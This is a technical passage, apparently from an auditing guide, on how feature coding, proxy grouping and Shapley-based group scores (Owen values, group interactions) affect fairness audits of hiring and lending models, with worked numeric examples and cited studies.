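| Model | q–m interaction | q–n interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12·q·m | 12 | 0 | 12 |
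| 12·q·(1 − n) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 6·q·(1 + m − n) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An auditor who looked only at the members column would report 12, 0 or 6 for what is in practice the same model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe the same problem in a medical model with separate columns for smokers and non-smokers. A non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer may be credited to either column or to both. To measure the effect of race, Hwang and colleagues add the scores of all the race columns.

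She should add the signed scores before taking absolute values. The sum recovers the full interaction here because q is the only other feature. With more features it may not, and she would need to score the columns as one player, a method covered in a later section.

Treating the columns separately also creates applicants who cannot exist. When m is known and n keeps its reference value, the model receives an applicant coded as both a member and a non-member. She can avoid this by treating race as a single input while she fills in absent features, then converting it to columns just before each query.

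### Binning ages and merging racial categories

Hwang and colleagues measured how ordinary choices about how to code features affect Shapley values. They used 2018 Virginia records from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Their main dataset had 46,144 people and eight features, which the models used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the first tests described here, they trained a new gradient-boosted model for each coding and scored it on data coded the same way.

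The comparison for age covered exact years, bands of equal width, and bands that each held about the same number of people. With fewer bands, age had a lower average score and was less often the most important feature. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. These drops are expected, because a wide band gives the model less information about a person's age. The new model may use age less, so an auditor can't conclude from the lower score alone that it hides anything.

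Hwang and colleagues also report that age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. Ranking the model's eight features would give only eight places, so this ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately. If a job variable has a dozen columns, age can drop a dozen places when that one variable becomes more important.

Race was first coded in four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other), then in two, with one category separated from the rest. Every two-category coding lowered race's average score. Separating White people from everyone else lowered the average only slightly, but race was then the most important feature for far fewer people. Separating Asian people from everyone else lowered both figures substantially. Yet among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average score was higher than under the original coding. A reader who saw only the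 overall average could therefore conclude that race had become less important for everyone, even though it was still the most important feature for some.

The researchers conclude that recoding shifts importance from race to other features. If the data contains proxies, this can happen without changing any decisions. Suppose a model gives 12 points to qualified members of group A and none to anyone else. The developer then merges groups A and B into one category and retrains. If surnames distinguish A from B perfectly, the new model can use surname to give everyone the same score as before. With baseline filling, the interaction between race and the qualification can fall from 12 to 0 while the interaction between surname and the qualification rises to 12. An auditor who compares only the race scores would think the model had improved, so she should also compare each original group's outputs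 before and after retraining.

In separate tests, Hwang and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and merged categories only in the data used to explain it. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories brought race's importance close to zero. In 98% of cases, the scores still added up to the model's original decision, so checking the total would not have revealed the merger. The auditor should ask for the preprocessing code and check that the records being explained have the same categories as those the deployed model receives.

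### Measuring the noise first

A change in scores after recoding may also be sampling error. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this for KernelSHAP and LIME, two common explanation methods whose scores change a little with each run because they rely on random samples. LIME makes many small random changes to a person's record, runs the model on each version and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

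Patel trained a random forest to predict high incomes from 1994 US census data and then kept it fixed. He explained its predictions for 120 people, first with their exact ages and then with each age replaced by the midpoint of its band. For comparison, he ran each method again on the exact ages with a different seed. The table shows the typical change in age's score after banding, divided by the typical change between two runs on the exact ages.

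| Age bands | KernelSHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3 of equal size | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 of equal size | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 of equal size | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Banding changed KernelSHAP's score by more than the noise in every case, but it clearly did so for LIME only with three bands. Anyone who compared a single LIME run before and after finer banding could have mistaken sampling variation for an effect of the bands. This doesn't necessarily make LIME more reliable, because its scores for age varied about six times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's in absolute terms, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

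Banding barely changed the order of the features. The typical correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. This differs from the large shifts in the American Community Survey data partly because Patel did not retrain the model and treated each categorical variable as one feature. He therefore ranked 12 features instead of the 106 that separate one-hot columns would have produced.

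The changes in KernelSHAP's scores were not simply errors either. Patel shows that explaining the fixed model with banded ages is mathematically the same as explaining it for people who really have the midpoint ages. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29. The model's predictions changed too, but usually not enough to change the predicted class. For between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, age's score changed by well more than the noise while the predicted class stayed the same. So an employer who shows that recoding left the decisions almost unchanged has not shown that the scores are comparable.

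The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so its ratios may not apply elsewhere. Its noise measure also leaves out variation from retraining, which can be much larger. Caraker and colleagues compared the two sources of variation in neural networks trained on the tumour data. When they explained one fixed network 20 times, 47 of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of runs. When they trained 20 networks instead, 380 pairs did. An auditor comparing scores from before and after retraining should therefore ask for results from several training seeds, since repeated explanations of one model would miss most of this variation.

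## Which features should be put in one group?

Scoring several proxies together as one player makes it much less important how credit is divided among them or which of them a retrained model uses. But the auditor first has to decide which inputs belong in the group. According to *groupShapley* (2021), which describes a way to score groups, there is no gold standard for this choice.

An analyst can build a group from subject knowledge, by finding which features predict the protected attribute, by clustering features that depend on one another, or by testing how the model combines features. Any of these methods can leave out proxies or include too many features.

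### What a wrong group costs

Suppose the employer uses the earlier model that multiplies the qualification q by the average of ten proxies. With baseline filling, a group of all ten has an interaction of 12 points with q. If the auditor leaves out one proxy, the group still has 10.8 points and the omitted proxy has 1.2, so she sees most of the effect. With conditional filling and proxies that are exact copies, the same oversight halves the group's score to 6 points. Nine copies carry no more information than one, so the group and the omitted proxy split the interaction equally, like the two copies in the earlier table.

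A group that includes too many features can cause a false alarm. Suppose the model is 12·q·e, where q is 1 if the applicant holds the qualification and e is 1 if the applicant has experience. The qualification alone correctly predicts race for eight of the ten past applicants, so an auditor might add it to the race group. With baseline filling, that group has an interaction of 12 with experience. The auditor would report that the model combines race with experience, when it only rewards experienced people who hold the qualification.

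A wide group can also hide a real effect. If she adds q to the group in the model with ten proxies, the interaction is between features within a single player. No input outside the group interacts with it, so the score she reports falls from 12 to 0.

### Listing inputs from subject knowledge

The simplest method is to go through the inputs and ask what each one reveals about protected attributes. The auditor needs documentation and people who know the field, but no race data and no access to the model. She should check each input's values as well as its name. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. One variable is each person's relationship to the householder, and its values include "husband" and "wife". Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, 19,715 are men,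 and of the 2,331 wives, 2,328 are women.

A single measure of association for the whole variable hides this. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between relationship and sex it is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because many people have other values, such as "not in family", which reveal little about sex.

People with subject knowledge can also identify inputs that reveal the attribute only in combination, which Weerts and colleagues call complex proxies. They give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls, where having attended reveals a person's sex only if the person is above a certain age.

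The list can contain only features that someone thought of. The physicians mentioned earlier, who could not tell patients' race from clinical notes, would probably have left those notes out. Experts may also group features by topic. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) puts counts of short and long payment delays into one group because both describe the same behaviour. That suits a lender who has to explain a refusal. An auditor looking for proxies for race needs a group that includes features from different topics, since surname, postcode and school have little in common besides their link to race.

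### Predicting the protected attribute

An auditor with data on race, or estimates of it, can use them to find which features to group. She trains a model to predict race from a set of features and measures its accuracy on records held out of training. If the model is clearly more accurate than guessing from each race's share of the data, the features jointly predict race. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the deployed one, so that the test can detect the patterns the deployed model could use.

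She should then set aside the inputs that predict race, train a new model on the rest, and repeat until the remaining inputs predict race no better than chance. This is safer than keeping only the fewest inputs that predict equally well. If surname and postcode carry the same information, dropping the postcode does not reduce accuracy, so the shorter list would leave a proxy outside the group.

A group of inputs can reveal a protected attribute more accurately than any single input in it. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) trained a linear model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities, using the 90 inputs that remained after they removed direct measures of race. Their protected attribute was the difference between a community's percentages of Black and White residents. The best single input had a squared correlation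 of 0.73 with this difference, while a weighted combination of 58 inputs had a squared correlation of at least 0.85. That combination varied about a third as much as the model's output.

Yeom and colleagues find such combinations by searching over every way of keeping all, part or none of each term in the linear model. The search takes less than a second but requires the model's coefficients. They could not access the model behind a Chicago police risk score, so they fitted a linear copy that explained about 80% of the variation in scores. An outside auditor could do the same, though the search detects only linear associations.

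They also point out that an input with no correlation to race can strengthen a proxy. Suppose one input is the sum of a race indicator (1 for group members, 0 for everyone else) and a regional adjustment, and a second input records the adjustment alone. The adjustment is unrelated to race, but subtracting it from the first input recovers the race indicator exactly. An auditor who first discarded every input uncorrelated with race would miss this.

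Weerts and colleagues warn that searching many sets of features produces false discoveries. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so tests with a 5% false-positive rate would flag nine or ten pairs on average even if no input were related to race. The auditor can search one half of her data and check the results in the other half.

Weerts and colleagues also distinguish proxy capacity (how well inputs can reveal the attribute) from proxy use (whether the model's outputs depend on those inputs). Prediction tests measure only capacity, so they can add inputs that the model ignores to the group. With baseline or marginal filling this does little harm, because an ignored input adds nothing to the group's score.

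### A capacity test for single inputs

Sharma (2026) proposes a standard test of proxy capacity in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research. Upstart has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them.

The test divides an input into regions, such as single categories or tenths of the data, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. It flags the input if that share reaches the threshold

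T = B·π / (1 − π + B·π)

where π is the group's share of all records and B is the factor by which the odds of membership must rise. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the data and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require the odds for the smaller group to rise about 614-fold.

Sharma tried the test on artificial inputs with 10,000 records each. In one, group members were concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the range. The input's correlation with membership was only 0.02, but the test's average result was 0.78, still below the threshold of 0.83 that Sharma had built the band to match. Two other inputs of the same strength averaged 0.81 and 0.74, so the test would often miss borderline proxies.

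On the Adult data, the test flagged husbands, wives and private household workers (94% of whom were women) as proxies for sex, and several countries of origin as proxies for race. The test can flag a value even if most people with that value are not in the group. Only 20% of people from the Dominican Republic were in the racial category "Other", but the test flagged the country because that category made up 0.8% of the data. White people made up 85.5% of the data, so a value would have had to be 99.1% White to be flagged, and none was.

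Using estimated race data weakens the test. If the estimate averages 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for non-members, a region where 95% of people are members appears to be 86% members. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails if the input was also used to estimate race, as a postcode often is.

The test checks inputs one at a time, so it cannot find joint proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. Suppose half of the applicants are group members and eleven inputs each match membership 70% of the time, with independent errors. Each input multiplies the odds of membership by only 2.3, far below 19. Yet a majority vote of the eleven identifies membership correctly for 92% of applicants.

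Sharma also proposes adjusting flagged inputs instead of deleting them, by adding a correction calculated from the lender's other inputs. In artificial data, every flagged input passed the test after adjustment, and strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of their benefit to the model's accuracy. But the lender's model also receives the other inputs, so it may be able to reconstruct the correction and undo it. A pass on the single-input test is therefore weak evidence about an adjusted input. The auditor should ask whether the developer made such adjustments and, if so, test each adjusted input together with the inputs used to correct it.

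### Clustering inputs that depend on one another

Inputs that carry the same information usually help to predict one another, so an auditor can group them without any race data. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues do this with the maximal information coefficient in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). The coefficient is a version of mutual information that runs from 0 for independent variables to 1. The distance between two inputs is 1 minus the coefficient. They start with each input in its own group and repeatedly merge the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, stopping when that distance exceeds a limit the analyst chooses, such as 0.7.

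The researchers demonstrated the coefficient on seven inputs. One group contained a variable and noisy versions of its square, its sine and a scaled copy. Two more inputs traced a noisy circle, and the seventh was independent of the rest. The coefficient recovered all three groups, while clustering by correlation joined only the variable and its scaled copy and left the other five on their own.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that marginal and conditional filling give the same group scores if the groups are independent of one another. An auditor with such groups would therefore not have to choose between the two methods.

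But the clusters reflect every kind of dependence, not only what inputs reveal about race. The procedure may group income with postcode because richer people live in certain areas, and it may separate weak proxies for race. For inputs with two values, the coefficient equals the mutual information in bits. If half of the applicants are members, two proxies that each match membership 90% of the time, with independent errors, are 0.68 apart, which is just close enough to group them at a limit of 0.7. Two that match it 70% of the time are 0.98 apart. The procedure would leave the eleven proxies above in separate groups.

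### Grouping by how the model combines inputs

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) forms groups by querying the model. Its program measures how much one input and all the remaining inputs add to the model's output together, then compares that with the sum of what the input adds alone and what the remaining inputs add without it. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, the input interacts with at least one of the remaining inputs. The program then splits them in half, tests each half, and repeats this until it finds the individual inputs responsible. It adds those to the group and checks whether the enlarged group interacts with anything else. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. With baseline or marginal filling, the auditor needs no race data.

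Sivill and Flach tried the program on three artificial models, each with seven inputs, and it found the correct groups in all three. On real data with conditional filling, the groups varied widely, and Sivill and Flach say it is hard to know how much correlation the tolerance should allow.

The main difficulty in an audit of race is that inputs that a model combines need not carry the same information. The model 4·p1 + 4·p2 + 4·p3 only adds its inputs, so baseline filling yields three separate groups even if all three inputs are proxies for race. The model with ten proxies multiplies each of them by q, so the program puts q and the proxies into one group of eleven, and the auditor can no longer see the interaction they are looking for. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that a single group of every input is not a useful explanation.

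Conditional filling would group the three proxies together in the additive model because they share information. If two inputs are grouped under conditional filling but not under marginal filling, they are related in the data but the model does not combine them.

### Two schools that swapped buildings

Some combinations of inputs reveal a protected attribute even though no input is related to it individually. Suppose a town's boys' school and girls' school swapped buildings in 2000. Let p1 be 1 for applicants who attended school in the south building, where the girls were before the swap, and let p2 be 1 for those who attended after the swap. The protected attribute a is 1 for women.

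| South building (p1) | After the swap (p2) | Woman (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An applicant is a woman if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, written a = p1 XOR p2 (exclusive or). If the four combinations of inputs are equally common, half of the applicants from each building are women, and so are half of those from each period. Each input alone therefore has no correlation or mutual information with sex, and the two inputs are independent of each other, but together they determine sex.

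Suppose the hiring model is 12·q·(p1 XOR p2), and half of each kind of applicant is qualified. For a qualified woman who attended the south building before the swap, marginal filling gives q an interaction of 1.5 points with p1 and 1.5 points with p2. An auditor with a threshold of 2 points would report neither. If the auditor scores p1 and p2 as one player, their interaction with q is 3 points, the same as if the model used sex directly.

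| Way of grouping | What the auditor needs | Does it find the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Documentation and local knowledge | Only if someone knows about the swap |
| Joint prediction | Data on sex and a flexible model | Yes, if she tests both inputs together |
| Clustering by dependence | Data on the inputs | No, because the two are independent |
| Shapley Sets | Access to the model | It groups them, but with q and without showing that they reveal sex |

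Joint prediction works only with a suitable model. A linear model of p1 and p2 predicts sex no better than guessing. A decision tree can also fail, because common programs add one split at a time and neither input improves the prediction by itself. The auditor can add a column for each pair of inputs that records their combined value. In the column for building and period, everyone with the value "south, before the swap" is a woman, so even Sharma's single-input test would flag that column. This method requires one column for every pair, and many more to find combinations of three.

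The result of Shapley Sets depends on which applicants the program compares. Even if the model were just 12·(p1 XOR p2), comparing two randomly chosen applicants would reveal the interaction only if they differed in both building and period, which happens a quarter of the time. Ten such comparisons would all miss it about 6% of the time.

### Legitimate inputs and overlapping groups

Like cohort Shapley, data-driven grouping methods cannot distinguish a proxy from a relevant but unevenly distributed qualification. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one input whose use seems justified. They ignore a proxy that depends on the exempt input, unless other inputs make the proxy much more closely associated with race than the exempt input alone is.

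One analysis of the Chicago risk score, which predicts involvement in shootings, exempted gang membership because it could plausibly cause such involvement. No remaining proxy then had a squared correlation with race above 0.033, compared with at least 0.06 before. The result depends on the exemption, which someone who distrusts police records of gang membership would reject.

When a qualification is disputed, an auditor can leave it out of the group for her main result and report a second result that includes it. The main result shows any interaction between the qualification and the proxies. Leaving the qualification out does not imply that the employer's use of it is lawful or fair.

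An input may also belong to two groups. First names often reveal both race and gender, but the usual calculation requires each input to belong to only one group. The auditor can run it once with first names in the race group and once with them in the gender group. Suppose the model is 12·q·n, where n is 1 for first names common among Black women. Each run then gives the group containing first names an interaction of 12 with q, but she cannot add the two scores because they count the same 12 points. Giving first names their own group prevents double counting but makes the race and gender groups too narrow. If she is concerned with the treatment of Black women, she can define the protected attribute as being a Black woman and build a single group for it.

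### Choosing groups before seeing the scores

The auditor should fix the groups before calculating any interaction scores. Twenty inputs allow more than a million groups, so anyone who tries enough of them can probably find one that supports the conclusion they want. She should also use the same groups for every applicant. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) notes that separate groupings for each person would make explanations hard to compare.

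An auditor who fixes her groups early and refuses to change them ignores useful evidence in the scores. In the example of the two schools, building and period have an interaction of 4.5 with each other, which might be the first sign that they belong together. She can use this evidence by keeping the original groups for her main finding, labeling any later ones as exploratory, and testing those on applicants whose scores she has not yet seen. Fixing groups in advance is also risky if the developer learns which inputs she has left out, so she may prefer to have a third party hold the list until the audit is over.

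She should also report several groups, each containing the one before. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with the group, and recalculating the group's importance at every step. Suppose a model multiplies q by the average of three proxies. With baseline filling, the group's interaction with q is 4 points for one proxy, 8 for two and 12 for all three. If the next step adds q, the group has no interaction with any feature outside it. With the whole sequence, a reader can tell whether the result depends on one convenient choice of group.

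Reporting several results also lets each side quote the one it prefers and creates more chances for a false alarm. The auditor can reduce both problems by naming the main grouping in advance. The order in which she adds inputs matters too. If she started with the input most correlated with the protected group and worked down, she would add the second of the two school inputs only after every input with some correlation to that group, possibly including qualifications.

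Finally, she should record who chose the groups, because those people may have an interest in the result. An employer may want a disputed input exempted, while a claimant may want it included. Sharma concedes that his framework reflects a lender's view and does not directly represent loan applicants. But naming people can expose them to pressure, and readers may judge a group by who chose it instead of whether it makes sense. She can publish people's roles instead of their names, and give a reason for each inclusion and exclusion so readers can check the choice itself.

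## How should a group of features be scored?

After choosing the members of a group, the auditor can score it by adding up the members' separate scores or by treating the group as one player and calculating a new score. The two methods can give very different results. In the earlier example with ten exact copies of group membership, the copies' Shapley values add up to 1.09 points under conditional filling, but the ten copies score 6 points when treated as one player.

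### Four scores for one group

The sum of the members' Shapley values is the easiest score to obtain, because existing software already computes them for single features. Adding this sum to the scores of the features outside the group also still gives the model's output for the applicant minus its output when no features are known.

*groupShapley* applies the Shapley formula to the group game instead. All members of a group enter at the same moment, so the auditor needs v only for sets that contain the whole group or none of it. If the group game has g players, the score of group A is

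φ(A) = Σ [ |T|! · (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(T ∪ A) − v(T) ]

where T runs over all sets of the other players, and |T| counts players, not features. Efficiency and symmetry still hold, but between groups. When the qualification q is the only player besides group G, the score is the average of two additions:

φ(G) = ½ · [v(G) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(G ∪ {q}) − v({q})]

The Owen value divides this group score among the members. It averages a feature's added contribution over only those orders in which each group's members appear consecutively. If a group contains proxies p1 and p2 but not q, then q can come before or after both proxies but not between them. The members' Owen values add up to the group's Shapley value.

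The group interaction is the SII calculated in the group game. When q and G are the only players, it is

I(q,G) = v(G ∪ {q}) − v({q}) − v(G) + v(∅)

An auditor needs this fourth score to tell whether a model combines the proxies with the qualification. If a model adds 6 points for the qualification and 6 for the average of the proxies, the proxy group has a Shapley value of 6, the same as in the model that multiplies them. The group interaction is 0 in the additive model and 12 in the multiplicative one.

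The table gives the scores for the two examples of divided credit, each with ten proxies, and for the two-of-three rule when the 12 points require a qualification.

| Example | Sum of members' Shapley values | Group's Shapley value | Owen value of each member | Sum of q–member interactions | Group interaction with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten proxies, baseline filling | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
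| Ten exact copies, conditional filling | 1.09 | 6 | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| Two of three proxies, baseline filling | 6 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

Grouping the copies restores their credit because q then comes before all of them more often. As m separate players, they share only 12/(m + 1) points. The group game has only two orders, and the group receives all 12 points in the one where it comes second, so it averages 6 points however many copies it contains.

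Merging exact copies therefore gives the group the same scores that membership would have if it were an input. These scores still depend on the filling method, as in the first example.

Without the qualification, the two-of-three rule shows how a proxy can look irrelevant when the auditor leaves it out of the group. If all three proxies form one group, the group scores 12 and has nothing outside it to interact with. If only p1 and p2 form the group, they still score 12 together, because they always secure the points without the third proxy. The third proxy then scores 0, as does its interaction with the group, even though its ordinary Shapley value was 4.

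### When summed Shapley values differ from the group's score

*groupShapley* proves that the sum and the group's own score agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of one another. A model in which proxies interact with a qualification violates the first condition, so an auditor who suspects such an interaction has no reason to expect the two to agree.

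Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with three inputs that average zero. The model multiplies x2 by x3 and ignores x1, which is related to x2 but not to x3. With conditional filling, the Shapley values of x1 and x2 add up to

½ · x2 · x3 − ⅙ · E[x2 | x1] · x3

where E[x2 | x1] is the average of x2 given x1. Scored as one player, x1 and x2 receive ½ · x2 · x3. The sum therefore depends on how well an unused input predicts a used one. Suppose the model is 12·x2·x3, with inputs of 1 or −1, and every input equals 1 for the applicant. The sum is then 6 if x1 says nothing about x2 and 4 if it is an exact copy. The group's score is 6 in both cases.

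Baseline filling ignores correlations, but summing the proxies' Shapley values can still give a misleading group score. For the model 12·q·p1·p2, each of the three features has a Shapley value of 4, so the proxies' values sum to 8. Treated as one player, the proxies score 6. The sum gives them two-thirds of the credit only because they are two of the three features.

The sum of the inputs' Shapley values can also change when a developer records the same information differently. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen and colleagues consider a model of loan defaults with one input for the number of short payment delays and another for the number of long ones. A developer could instead record the total number of delays and the number of long ones. For an applicant with no short delays and 40 long ones, either the delays or a third input is enough to raise the predicted probability of default from almost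 0 to almost 1. Under the first coding, the count of short delays is zero and contributes nothing, so the delay inputs' Shapley values add up to about ½. Under the second, both delay inputs equal 40 and either is enough, so each receives about ⅓ and their sum rises to ⅔, while the group's score stays at ½.

Chen and colleagues prove that any reversible recoding within the group leaves its baseline score unchanged. Many of the coding choices described earlier therefore cannot affect an audit that uses this score, but merging categories can, because it loses information and so cannot be reversed.

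### Dividing the credit within a group

An employer can't tell from a group score which input to change. The Owen value helps because it splits the group's score among its members without changing the total. With two exact copies and q, each copy receives 3 points instead of the 2 it receives as a separate player. With ten copies, each receives 0.6 points, which is still below a threshold of 2. The auditor should therefore apply the threshold to the group before she looks at its members.

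Miroshnikov and colleagues also discuss the two-step Shapley value, which takes less computation. It first scores each member in a game played only within the group, then divides the rest of the group's score equally. This can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the model is 12·q·p1 and the auditor groups p1 with an unused input, p2. With baseline filling, neither adds anything without q, so both score 0 in the first step and each receives 3 of the group's 6 points in the second. The Owen value gives 6 to p1 and 0 to p2. An auditor who wants to tell the employer which proxy the model uses should choose the Owen value, even though it takes more computation.

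### When adding up pairwise interactions is enough

Developers often supply a table of pairwise interactions for single features. In each row of the table above, the interactions between q and the group's members add up to the group interaction. They always do if q is the only feature outside the group.

The proof uses the earlier rule that the interaction between q and a member is the member's Shapley value when q is always present, minus its Shapley value when q is absent. With q set aside in this way, the members are the only players left. By efficiency, their Shapley values add up to v(G ∪ {q}) − v({q}) when q is present and to v(G) − v(∅) when it is absent. Subtracting the second total from the first gives

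Σ SII(q,p) = v(G ∪ {q}) − v({q}) − v(G) + v(∅) = I(q,G)

where the sum runs over every member p of the group. The result holds for any model and any filling method, provided that the auditor adds the scores with their signs.

It also limits how large a group interaction can be when the individual scores are small. If each of m members has an interaction with q smaller than t points in absolute value, the group interaction must be smaller than m·t in absolute value. A developer who reports that none of twelve proxies reaches 2 points has therefore ruled out only a group interaction of 24 points or more. Ruling out one of 2 points or more this way would require every score to be below about 0.17. An auditor who has the scores can add them instead of using the bound, but their errors also accumulate. If each of the twelve scores has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of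 0.3 points, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 1 point.

Most models have other features outside the group, and then adding up the separate proxy interactions may give the wrong group score. Suppose an applicant receives 12 points only if q, a referral r and two proxies all equal 1, so the model is 12·q·r·p1·p2. With baseline filling, the only non-zero dividend is 12, for all four features together. Each pair of features receives a third of it, so the two q–proxy interactions are 4 points each and add up to 8. In the group game, the two proxies count as one player, which leaves three players. Each pair of players then receives half of the dividend, so the interaction between q and the group is 6.

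Adding the group members' interactions with q gives the exact group interaction if no set with a nonzero dividend contains q, another feature outside the group, and two or more members. If a set contains k members and u outside features, including q, the sum of the q–member interactions includes k/(k + u − 1) of the set's dividend, whereas the group interaction includes 1/u. These fractions are equal only if k = 1 or u = 1.

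The sum was too large in the referral example, but redundancy can make it far too small. Suppose the 12 points require q, r and group membership, the three are unrelated, and m exact copies record group membership. With conditional filling and values of 1 and −1, the q–copy interactions add up to 12/(m + 1). For ten copies, each interaction is about 0.11 and the sum is 1.09, but the group interaction is 6. An auditor who applied the bound here would see ten scores below 0.2 and wrongly rule out a group interaction of 2 points or more.

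She cannot correct the sum using only the table of pairs. If other features are outside the group, she has to ask the developer for a score calculated in the group game, or query the model herself. The one-hot columns for race raise the same problem. If m marks members and n marks non-members, the models 12·q·r·m and 12·q·r·m·(1 − n) give the same output for every real applicant. If the reference is an unqualified non-member without a referral, the interactions between q and the two columns add up to 6 in the first model and 8 in the second. The interaction between q and the columns as a group is 6 in both.

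### Scores that answer a different question

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, August 2026) is a guide that compares scores for single players (here, features), sets of players and numbers of players. Scores for numbers of players measure how much the output changes on average when one more feature becomes known, regardless of which one, so they are of little use for finding proxies. For sets, the guide distinguishes the joint effect among the members from the contribution of the whole set as an inseparable unit. A group can score high as a unit because its members work together or because several of them matter separately. For example, the two-of-three rule and the additive model 4·p1 + 4·p2 + 4·p3 both give the group of three proxies 12 points.

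In *Joint Shapley Values*, Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) try to score sets directly. They let features arrive in sets as well as one at a time, and average what each set adds to the features already present. The analyst chooses a maximum set size, and the output is divided among all sets up to that size. Under the two-of-three rule with a maximum of two, each proxy scores 1.33 and each pair 2.67. With a maximum of three, the full set scores only 1.71, although the three proxies produce all 12 points, because the rest is divided among six smaller sets. Redundancy lowers the scores further. For q and two exact copies under conditional filling, with a maximum of two, the pair of copies scores 0.67, no more than either copy alone. An auditor cannot use a joint Shapley value as a group's total influence, because it is only one set's share of an output divided among overlapping sets.

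Shapley-Owen effects apply the SII to variance instead of one applicant's output. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, defines v(S) as the variance of the average output given the features in S, and proposes limits on the scores of sensitive inputs and sets of inputs. In one example, a rule has three independent inputs, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5. The output equals x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise. The pair of x2 and x3 has a Shapley-Owen effect of 0, so Ruess concludes that one may call the decision "completely unbiased" with respect to that pair.

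An auditor should not adopt that reading. Suppose x1 is a qualification and the other two inputs are proxies. Everyone whose proxies both equal 1 is accepted, and everyone whose proxies both equal 0 is rejected. The output's variance is ¼, and the two proxies alone explain ⅛, or half of it. Scored as one player, they receive three-quarters of the variance. The zero score means only that their joint effect averages to zero in this game.

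Naudot and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from different groupings, because a new grouping creates a new game. For the model 12·q·r·a, the interaction between the qualification q and membership a is 6 with baseline filling. If the auditor merges q and the referral r into one player called "merit", the interaction between merit and membership is 12. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know which features were scored individually.

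The same warning applies to a sequence of growing groups. Suppose the auditor uses conditional filling and merges ten exact copies into a group one at a time, leaving q outside it. A group of k copies acts like one copy among 11 − k, so its interaction with q is 12/(11 − k). The interaction is 1.2 points for one copy, 2 for five, 6 for nine and 12 for all ten. The final step adds 6 points even though the tenth copy contains no new information, so the increase at each step does not measure what the added proxy contributes.

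### Effects that still cancel

Scoring redundant features as a group recovers the credit that was split among them, but opposite effects within the group can still cancel in its score. Suppose the model is q·(10·p1 − 10·p2) and the applicant has q = p1 = p2 = 1. With baseline filling, q has an interaction of 10 with p1 and −10 with p2. Its interaction with the group is 0, and so is the group's Shapley value. The members' Owen values are 5 and −5, so an auditor who reported them alongside the group score would notice the conflict. She could also add the absolute values of q's interactions with the members, which total 20 here. A total far above the group score indicates that the members' effects offset one another.

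As with the earlier proxies of opposite sign, the zero is correct for everyone if the two proxies always agree. Harris and colleagues call such a case a cancellation effect. They score the model x1 + x2 when x2 is always 1 − x1, so every real output is 1. Each input has an average absolute score of 0.122, while the pair scores 0, compared with 0.061 when the inputs are independent. If the proxies sometimes disagree, the auditor should separately score the applicants for whom they do. In the model above, a qualified applicant with p1 = 1 and p2 = 0 has a group interaction of 10.

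Effects can also cancel across the features outside the group. Suppose a model gives 12 points to anyone with at least two of three things: a qualification, a referral and membership of the protected group, which it infers from ten proxies. Merging the proxies into one player gives the auditor the two-of-three game again. The joint effect of the merged proxies and the qualification is +12 without the referral and −12 with it, so the group interaction is 0. Choosing different members for the group will not change this, because the cancellation happens outside it. As with single proxies, the auditor needs the range of joint effects as well as the average.

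### Computing cost

Exact group scores often take little computation. If the auditor merges twelve of 20 features into one player, the number of sets falls from 1,048,576 to 512. *groupShapley* reports that replacing 50 features with five groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. When q is the only feature outside the group, the group interaction needs only four values, so an auditor who can query the model doesn't need to calculate the pairwise scores first.

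The saving may disappear if she wants the group members' Owen values. With twelve proxies in one group and eight separate features, every set of features can come first in some permitted order, so exact Owen values still require all 1,048,576 sets. Four groups of five would require only 976. The two-step Shapley value needs about 4,600 sets for the group of twelve, which makes it appealing even though it can credit unused inputs.

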